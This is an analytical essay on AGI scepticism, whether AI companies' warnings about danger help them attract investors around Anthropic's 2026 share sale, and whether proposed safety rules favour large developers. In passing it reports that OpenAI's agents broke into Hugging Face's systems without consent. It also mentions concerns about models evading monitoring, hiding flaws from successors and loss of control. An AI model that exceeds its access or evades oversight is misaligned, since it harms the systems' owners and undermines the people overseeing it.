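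LeCun's statements in autumn 2026 focused more on the physical world. In Seoul in October, he said that language models excel at coding and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, yet there was still no "level-5" self-driving car, meaning one that can drive anywhere in any conditions. Other users objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that driverless taxis already carry passengers, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

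LeCun is right that people learn physical skills from far less practice, but that doesn't settle whether AGI is near in the sense the companies mean. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects AGI within a couple of years but describes it as handling almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. A system could do all of that without being able to drive, so Brockman and LeCun could both be right.

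LeCun also has a company to promote. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models. AMI has raised $1.03 billion, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, and promises systems that are "controllable and safe". LeCun says language models can never be made safe, so he too warns about a danger his own product would avoid. He benefits if investors think language models are a dead end, just as Amodei benefits if they think the opposite. But LeCun made the same argument while at Meta, which was spending heavily on language models, so AMI can't be the reason he believes it.

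In June 2026 he made his most specific forecast, that by early 2027 everyone would see the need for a different approach. That date is only weeks away, and investors and the leading companies show little sign of agreeing.

### Marcus on unfamiliar problems

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks learn patterns from their training examples without learning the rule behind them. In one of his early demonstrations, a network learned to copy even binary numbers but failed to copy odd ones, because none of its training examples had a 1 in the last place. A person who had grasped the rule "copy the number" would have copied the odd numbers too. In 2012 he wrote in The New Yorker that deep learning had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences", a passage he quotes in *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*.

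He often cites the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The same short procedure works for any number of discs, although the number of moves grows quickly, from 7 for three discs to 1,023 for ten. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that language models could solve small versions but failed on larger ones.

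Marcus thinks the solution is "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines a neural network with conventional software that follows explicit rules. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he describes a Tufts University study that compared such a hybrid with two robot-control models related to language models. On a three-block puzzle, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the better robot model 34%. On a four-block version that was new to all of them, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the robot models never finished.

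The test suited the hybrid, since its planning software is designed for this kind of puzzle. An ordinary language model can also solve the Tower of Hanoi with any number of discs if allowed to write and run a short program. Marcus would call that combination neurosymbolic too, which makes his position harder to refute but also less pessimistic, because companies can add ordinary software quickly if that is enough to fix the problem.

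In a November 2026 interview, Marcus accused the companies of surrounding their models with conventional software, known as a harness, while telling the public that progress came from making the models bigger. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) rejects the charge of concealment, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles about harnesses, but it agrees that harnesses matter. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses games the models have never seen, a better harness raised one Google model's score from 63.9% to 99.1%. But the best score with a minimal harness also rose, from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November, so the models themselves have become much better at unfamiliar tasks, which is hard to reconcile with Marcus's main claim.

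Marcus's predictions have a mixed record. In September 2024 he accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, as Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. He was not alone, since forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035 only days before one was announced. In summer 2025 he saw no evidence that language models could outcompete human scientists except in menial work such as "autocomplete for coding". Results in mathematics have since made that claim outdated. He also said it "beggars belief" that all the models' weaknesses would disappear within 24 to 36 months, and that period has not ended.

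After OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) conceded in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the new system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", but complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its methods for anyone to tell. In November he called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it did not mean AGI had arrived, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. Alpöge's role is a good reason to think that AGI isn't here yet, but a weaker reason to think it is far off.

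Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little else. The comparison is poor because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people use Claude models for many kinds of work. Marcus makes a stronger point about Lean, the language in which Alpöge wrote the proof. Lean's software checks every step of a proof, and its library has more than two million lines of mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus predicted in 2024 that methods relying on such checks would help mathematics more than other fields.

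Still, Lean could show that the crucial ideas in the proof worked, but it did not come up with them. In the letter quoted in Thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits Claude with those ideas and writes that it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Marcus's stake is mostly his reputation. He is a professor emeritus at New York University and sold his first AI start-up, Geometric Intelligence, to Uber. His newsletter's most popular essay is the one in which he called the Apple study a knockout blow for language models. Deciding that the companies were right would hurt his reputation and probably lose him readers.

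### What AI researchers thought in early 2025

Many other researchers share LeCun and Marcus's doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 researchers for a report it published in March 2025. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches", which means using more data and computing power, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

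Salvaggio's headline overstates the survey result. The question was about a method, not about when AGI would arrive, so a researcher who expected a new technique to produce AGI by 2028 could have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2100.

The survey also predates the results of 2026, and nobody knows how the same people would answer now. In July 2026, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. The sceptics it describes mostly have a hunch that such a crude strategy can't produce superintelligence.

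### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in charge of them. It separates the invention of a method from the development of useful products, and both from the much slower process of organisations changing how they work. The argument doesn't depend on language models being bad at anything.

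Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories took about forty years to become much more productive as a result. At first, owners replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill people and regulators are right to be cautious.

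They also distinguish capability from power. A system that gives brilliant advice can't do much until someone gives it money, access to equipment or permission to act. They expect people to keep control of these things, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They predicted that the largest economic effects would take decades, and that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

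Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis since their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which was about AI products that don't work. The education writer Audrey Watters argues in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026) that calling AI "normal" is a very different kind of claim. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say they have shifted their focus from AI's present effects to its medium-term future. They are turning their "normal technology" essay into a book for publication in 2027, so they too have a commercial interest.

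In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI hadn't replaced software engineers and wouldn't. In August they argued from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The August essay is the most recent in *At a glance*, their list of their main work, and it predates the Riemann proof.

People have adopted AI faster than factories adopted electricity. ChatGPT gained more than a billion weekly users in about four years, and Anthropic's large business customers have multiplied. But this growth doesn't refute the argument, because a company can buy AI long before it reorganises around it.

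Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what is holding AI back. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), he wrote after the Riemann proof that the remaining gaps were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", not intelligence. Wang thinks AI will soon get past these obstacles, while Narayanan and Kapoor think dealing with them is most of the work.

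AI could also speed up its own adoption. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole disagreement is about whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities, including managing other AIs. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI could redesign a factory. Customers, courts and regulators would still take time to trust the results, so adoption might be faster than it was for electricity but not sudden.

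The argument is least reassuring about dangers that don't depend on widespread adoption. A criminal can use a capable model without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without its consent. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent a large speed-up in AI research.

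### What success in mathematics and coding changes

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about what happens after a model becomes capable, so the recent results do not require them to revise it. LeCun can also keep his claim about the physical world, and he had already acknowledged in February that language models were strong in code, mathematics and law. However, he needs to revise his claim about planning, because agents now carry out long tasks on computers.

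Marcus has the most to revise, because a system that contributes original ideas to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can reason about problems that nobody has solved before. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about sceptics who dismiss each achievement and then name another that would change their minds. Marcus's response to the Riemann proof partly fits that description. But he can still defend the narrower claim that language models reason reliably only where something can check their answers, a claim he came close to making in 2024. If he is right, AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still make bad mistakes in medicine or business.

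This does little to reassure Eliezer Yudkowsky, who responded to the Riemann proof by saying that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including "make AI better at making AI". Parts of AI research do have such tests, as mathematics does, since a company can measure whether a change makes a model train faster or score higher. It is harder to test whether an idea is worth pursuing, and Narayanan and Kapoor's August case studies suggest that agents still struggled with such open-ended research.

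## Whether warnings bring in money

Investors have to decide what an AI company is worth long before anyone knows how close AGI is, and critics say that warnings raise their estimates. Anthropic raised about $81 billion from the public in a share sale in November 2026, after its leaders had spent the autumn talking about catastrophe. The sale is poor evidence for or against the critics' claim, and Anthropic's prospectus is more informative than the share price.

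### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus on October 26, and journalists mostly wrote about how much of it covered risk. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, which sold shares in June. That is 28% for Anthropic and at most 15% for SpaceX. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, a leaked earlier draft had 80 such pages out of 261, so the proportion barely changed.

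These counts prove little, because American securities law gives companies a reason to list many risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a new listing can sue the company if it left an important fact out of its registration statement, without showing that anyone meant to deceive them. Suppose Anthropic had not disclosed dangerous behaviour by its models, and after an accident the shares fell from the $83 offer price to $50. Buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or $32 billion on the 980 million shares sold, unless Anthropic showed that something else had caused the fall. A lawyer can add a page of warnings in a few hours. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks. Some of Anthropic's are ordinary, such as losing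 key staff or running short of computing power.

Anthropic warns of existential risk from advanced AI, particularly if people misuse it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes another passage, in which the risk arises if developers don't build and release AI "responsibly". A reader could take both passages as an argument for buying shares in a responsible developer, which is how Anthropic describes itself.

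Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers the industry in his newsletter thezvi, thinks Anthropic played the danger down. He says this text mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats misbehaving models as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. Mowshowitz is far more worried about AI than most investors are, so he would probably find almost any lawyer's version too mild. Still, a founder who wanted to sell shares by frightening people would hardly have chosen this wording.

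If danger works as advertising, a company should emphasise it most in its prospectus, whose readers are deciding whether to buy. Founders who believe their own warnings should be blunt there too. But whatever the founders believed, lawyers would advise them to mention every danger and dramatise none, and Anthropic's prospectus roughly does that. Its muted text therefore reveals little about sincerity, but it is weak evidence against the idea that Anthropic thinks professional investors like hearing about extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) also treated extinction as a risk to disclose rather than a selling point. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September, it called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how the lawyers would handle it.

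Critics can fairly reply that investors had already read Amodei's warnings in September. But Anthropic also makes direct claims to investors about AI's power, so it has little need to suggest that power through warnings of catastrophe. It tells them that AI will transform the economy more than "industrialization, electricity, semiconductors, and the internet" did, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

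### A business plan that is also a warning

Promise and danger are hardest to separate in what Anthropic writes about using AI to build better AI, because investors learn about the same ability from both. Mowshowitz considers recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Among the risks, Anthropic warns that models could pass on flaws to their successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too fast for anyone to test them properly.

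*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of this part and shows that Anthropic revised it twice before the sale. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. Lawyers have good reason to insist on such a change, because American courts have found it misleading to present something as merely possible when it has already happened.

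On November 10 Anthropic disclosed that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. The company meets it when it makes, or expects to make, two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on models it expects to build, which it did not identify.

This was one of the most dramatic statements Anthropic made all year, yet Zinner found no separate announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that used danger as advertising would probably have publicized it more. Anthropic may have kept quiet because regulators restrict what a company can say in public while it is selling shares, but that would also mean lawyers controlled the message.

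The claim had some outside support. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports on an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI itself. METR takes no payment for such work, though it relied on data and interviews that Anthropic provided. It published its findings on November 5, two weeks before the shares began trading.

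### The price, and who got the money

Anthropic first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, then settled on $83 on November 18. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold about 956 million new shares and existing holders sold about 24 million, for a total of $81.3 billion. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. Several of the seven sell chips or cloud services to Anthropic, so they had reasons to invest that ordinary buyers did not. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

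Reports of Anthropic's value range from $1.27 trillion to $2 trillion because they use different share prices and share counts. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives the value at the first day's close as $1.27 trillion for existing shares and $1.75 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, for example to employees. Dividing these figures by the closing price of $97.17 gives about 13 billion existing shares and 18 billion in all. The 18 billion shares were worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $2 trillion at the opening price, which Moran (2026) uses in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

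Whether the sale is the largest ever also depends on which shares are counted. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, then reached $85.7 billion when its banks used an option to sell extra shares. Anthropic's $81.3 billion is more than the first figure but less than the second. Anthropic's banks have a similar option, which could bring its total to $93.5 billion.

After Anthropic's IPO, each of the seven founders held a stake worth about $20 billion or more. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 245,259,100 shares for Amodei at the end of September, including stock options and some shares that he can vote but does not own. If the 24 million shares sold by existing holders came from the founders in equal parts, each founder received about $280 million. On that assumption, Amodei's remaining holding was worth $20.1 billion at the offer price, which matches Reuters' estimate in Mint's *Anthropic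 IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*, and $23.5 billion at the first day's close. The lower figures in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, about $260 million sold and $18 billion kept, date from before Anthropic raised the price.

Amodei wrote in January that all seven of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That makes personal greed a weaker explanation for the warnings, but the founders could still want a high valuation for the company's sake.

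### Why the sale can't settle the question

Investors had obvious reasons to buy Anthropic's shares that had nothing to do with fear of AI. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, and it was the first company devoted to frontier models whose shares the public could buy. The first-day rise in its share price was also unremarkable, since the average first-day gain for American listings since 1980 is about 19%, according to Ritter's long-running figures.

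Anthropic's expected value fell before its IPO, which counts against the theory that the warnings work as advertising. In mid-August shareholders were talking about a value of $2 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That fell to about $1.3 trillion as quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay on pacing both came between the two estimates. The value might have fallen further without them, but there is no way to test that. If warnings do raise the price, they didn't raise it enough to make up for slower growth.

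Investors may also have no reason to care about extinction. Mowshowitz remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. A purely rational buyer considers only futures in which the stock market still exists, so a warning about extinction could leave the share price unchanged. Lesser disasters do matter to investors, who would survive them but lose money through lawsuits and bans. Anthropic admits in its filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

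The next few years should provide a better test. *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has indicated this is probably its last share issue for the foreseeable future, partly because it can now borrow more easily. Lenders collect the same interest however powerful Claude becomes, so hints that it will be enormously powerful should appeal to them less than to shareholders. If Anthropic's warnings were partly a way to sell shares, it should now tone them down. This prediction is imprecise because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and will still want a high share price, but its new shareholders can't make it change its tone, since the founders control 50.1% of the votes.

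### The calendar of 2026

Critics often point to timing. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had filed confidentially for a stock listing. Three days later it published its warning about self-improvement and its appeal for an industry-wide pause, and Fortune (2026) remarked on the coincidence. The table shows some of the year's warnings alongside funding rounds, steps toward stock listings and open-weight releases. The figures for OpenAI's March funding round come from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

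| 2026 | Warnings | Funding and listings | Open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology* | – | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 |
| February | – | Anthropic raises $30 billion at a value of $380 billion | – |
| March | – | OpenAI reports a $122 billion round at a value of $852 billion | – |
| May | – | Anthropic raises money at a value of $965 billion | – |
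| June | Anthropic warns about self-improvement (June 4); OpenAI asks for a body that could slow development | Anthropic files confidentially (June 1); OpenAI files confidentially; SpaceX lists | – |
| July | OpenAI announces its models' "unprecedented" break-in (July 21) | – | Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
| August | – | – | Meta's Muse Glimmer (August 10) |
| September | Coxon resigns; Amodei asks for pacing (September 12); Altman cites safety as a reason not to list | – | – |
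| October | Anthropic describes existential risk in its prospectus | Anthropic files publicly (October 26) | Meta's Muse Spark Open |
| November | Anthropic discloses that it has met its threshold (November 10) | Anthropic sells its shares (November 18) | – |

Timing like Anthropic's in June, which looks bad for the company, can easily arise by chance. The last two columns contain twelve events. If these fell at random over a year, a warning published on any given day would have about a 63% chance of falling within two weeks of at least one.

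A strong open-weight model threatens Anthropic's prices and, if Anthropic is right about the risks, public safety. Either concern would explain why Amodei published his post on open weights in late July, soon after Kimi K3 came out.

Dates can rule out some explanations. For instance, OpenAI's proposal in June can't have helped it raise money in March. It would show more if companies warned before they raised money and stopped warning afterwards over many years, but one eventful year isn't enough to establish that pattern.

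### What warnings have cost

Anthropic's warnings may have hurt its business by contributing to the June order that made it withdraw Fable and Mythos, its two most advanced models. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, describes the government's new powers over such models as a licensing system in practice. Officials probably find it easier to restrict a technology when its makers keep calling it dangerous. But Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, so its warnings may have had little to do with the order. Any financial damage is hard to see in its accounts, because revenue grew by 145% in the quarter when the withdrawal began.

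OpenAI's delayed listing is harder to interpret. Altman gave safety as the reason, and WGCU reports that he postponed the sale, probably until next year, after the break-in at Hugging Face. If that was the whole reason, OpenAI put safety ahead of raising what could have been tens of billions of dollars and of listing before its main rival. But its sales growth stalled at about the same time, shares in AI companies were falling, and citing safety would look better than citing a bad market. Altman told a conference in November, "We will go public at some point."

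The clearest example of a company's words being used against it is a lawsuit that Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed on November 12 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reports that the nonprofits cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. According to Moran, they accuse the developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. A defendant who has publicly predicted a harm can hardly argue that nobody foresaw it, so a warning that protects Anthropic against shareholder lawsuits may help other people who sue it. Investors seemed untroubled and paid more than the proposed price range six days later.

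Acting on the warnings would cost much more than issuing them. Anthropic concedes in its filing that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors. At the opening bell, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally and will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. If Anthropic delayed a profitable model for a long time while rivals went ahead, that would be much better evidence of sincerity than anything in the prospectus.

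Costs like these make a company less likely to raise a false alarm, but how much less depends on what it expects to gain from a warning, which is harder to measure than the costs.

### How to measure a warning's effect

Economists have shown that words alone can influence investors during a boom. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that added ".com" or something similar to their names in the late 1990s. Their shares beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, whether or not the business had much to do with the internet. But the new names appealed to investors' hopes, and warnings that appeal to fear may affect investors differently.

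Research on how investors respond to AI has mostly looked at products rather than warnings. Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang found in *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023) that after ChatGPT's release, companies whose employees did work that AI could help with had daily returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than other companies. Investors were responding to an AI product they could try for themselves.

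In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years, or dead, have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. News that made either future seem more likely should therefore raise long-term yields. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors either expected less growth than before or thought extreme outcomes, good and bad, had become less likely.

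That result counts against the view that each new model convinces markets that AGI is coming. It provides little evidence about whether warnings help the companies that give them. Bond yields also respond to inflation and central banks, the sample of releases is small, and a company's shares could rise even if bond investors did not react.

Anthropic has had a public share price only since November 19. A researcher could now record the minute each warning appeared and compare how Anthropic's shares and those of similar companies moved over the following hours. The researcher would have to exclude warnings that came with a new model or financial results, as well as warnings that contained news about capability. Anthropic's disclosure of November 10 would be excluded for the last reason, because investors could have bought shares on hearing of faster progress without caring about the danger.

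Such a study would need a lot of warnings. If Anthropic's shares typically move by 4% a day for reasons that don't affect similar companies, a researcher using daily prices would need about 125 separate warnings for an 80% chance of detecting a 1% effect. An effect of that size would still be worth nearly $13 billion, based on Anthropic's value at the first day's close.

A quicker test would be an experiment that gives professional investors real money to divide among several companies and randomly assigns them to read different descriptions of the same AI developer. One group would read only the developer's financial accounts. A second would also read that its models may soon do most of the work of a research laboratory. A third would read the same claim with a warning that such models could escape human control. If the second group invested more in the developer than the first, that would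 show only that claims about capability attract investment. The theory that warnings work as advertising would be supported only if the third group invested more than the second.

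## Who would gain from the rules the companies ask for

A new rule protects Anthropic or OpenAI from competition only if it costs their rivals more than it costs them. That depends on which companies the rule covers, who pays for the testing, who chooses the testers, and how the rule treats models that anyone can download. In October 2025 David Sacks said that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", an accusation mostly about motive. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, answered that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern. He may well be right, but a sincere person can still ask for a rule that shuts out competitors.

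### What Amodei and Altman have proposed

The most detailed proposal is the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. Large developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would also have to publish the results and bring in at least one outside evaluator, and a government agency could fine them or block further releases. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release.

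In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed the three steps that Dave Karpf criticised: evaluators inside the labs, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments. Evaluators such as METR would have the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this step immediately. The companies would agree on limits and safety standards, with government support where the law made that difficult.

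On November 30 he added five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

- Companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test and audit the models. Officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
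- Independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and officials could extend the wait.
- Officials could also block a model that reached a given level of ability without safety and security to match.

A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a looser plan, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Amodei wants a law, whereas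 OpenAI's plan relies on an agreement among the labs.

OpenAI would set the limits mainly by perplexity, or pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure ignores the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. According to his figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and o3 a slightly worse 0.902, but o3 scored 149 on an index of general ability and GPT-4.5 only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

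Anthropic may have a reason to dislike a limit on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the company's unreleased November model has a much lower loss than earlier ones, so the limit might affect Anthropic early. But Kaplan's best example uses OpenAI's models and is valid regardless of his motive.

| Proposal | Companies covered | Who pays the evaluators | Who chooses them | Open weights |
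|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Large developers, by computing and money | Developers at first; perhaps government or a common industry fund | Developers at first; perhaps random assignment later | No separate rule |
| Amodei's three steps, September | Frontier companies | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR takes no payment | Anthropic chose its own | No separate rule |
| Amodei's five principles, November | Companies at or near the frontier | Would depend on the law | Government agencies, or testers they license | Same tests as closed models, on his July position |
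| OpenAI's limits, November | Every frontier lab | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |

### What a $20 million rule would cost

Suppose a law made every developer spend $20 million a year on audits. A company with yearly revenue of $35 billion, a little more than Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026, would spend about 0.06% of its revenue on them. A company with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. If the companies were asking for a law like that, the critics would have a very strong case.

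Anthropic's framework exempts smaller companies. It covers only developers that use more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs) to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

| Yearly AI revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with the $500 million threshold |
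|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $50 million | 40% | None, unless it spends over $1 billion on research |

The threshold spares start-ups the burden, but among the companies it covers, the one with $600 million in revenue still pays nearly 60 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does. Medium-sized challengers therefore have the most to fear from Anthropic's rule, and they are also more likely than tiny start-ups to take Anthropic's customers. Congress could fix this by charging for audits in proportion to revenue. Anthropic proposes scaling fines this way, but not audit charges.

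Anthropic has raised the revenue threshold in its proposed rules, which helps smaller rivals. In July 2025 it suggested covering companies with about $100 million in revenue, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. By June 2026 the figure was $500 million. A company trying to burden its rivals would have lowered the threshold. However, California had adopted a $500 million threshold in law in the meantime, so Anthropic may have copied the state.

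Thresholds based on training compute are less reliable than they look. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. California's law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, so it could miss some of the most capable models on the market. Anthropic's framework sets a lower threshold, which covers more of the company's own models.

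Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers as companies, because rules that define dangerous models by the computing used to train them quickly go out of date. Dean Ball went on to work in the Trump White House, so this idea has support well outside Anthropic's circle. However, a small company could build something dangerous and face none of the rules.

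### How the same rule could weigh more on open models

A size threshold can apply to a developer that gives its models away, because it counts computing and research spending as well as sales. Anthropic's proposed rule would have covered Meta, which spends far more than $1 billion a year on AI research and used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024.

DeepSeek's V3, from the same year, would have fallen below the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Newer models are bigger, but a compute threshold still favours developers that use less compute, so it would be an odd choice for a company whose main aim was to stop cheap Chinese models.

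The rule could hurt an open-weight developer it covers more than Anthropic, though. Under the framework, the agency could act if a model "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards active. A closed model might pass because its developer screens every question, while an open model with the same knowledge of viruses might fail because any user can remove the screening. The agency could also order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which Meta could not do with downloaded copies.

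Anthropic can answer that one model is more dangerous than the other, and for biology that is a good answer. The rule would still give closed developers a commercial advantage, which would grow as more models became capable enough to fail the test.

A law could make Meta wait 90 days before using its new model to build a better one, but if Meta had already published the weights, developers outside the law's reach could start at once. To prevent that head start, Congress would have to delay the release of the weights too.

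### Who picks the evaluators, and who pays them

Conrad Stosz complains that the companies want to pick their own evaluators, which is a fair description of current practice. He also told the Associated Press, in an article carried by the Los Angeles Times, that even the evaluators' forum he chairs was unsure what Amodei and Altman meant by "embedding". Stosz works for an evaluator that has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he has a stake in how evaluators are chosen.

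The framework requires developers to engage an evaluator within six months but leaves most of the safeguards for evaluators' independence optional. Evaluators would have to certify that they are independent. Their money could come from the government or a common industry fund, and an agency could assign highly rated evaluators at random so that a company couldn't choose a lenient one. If adopted, these measures would largely answer Dave Karpf's objection about pay.

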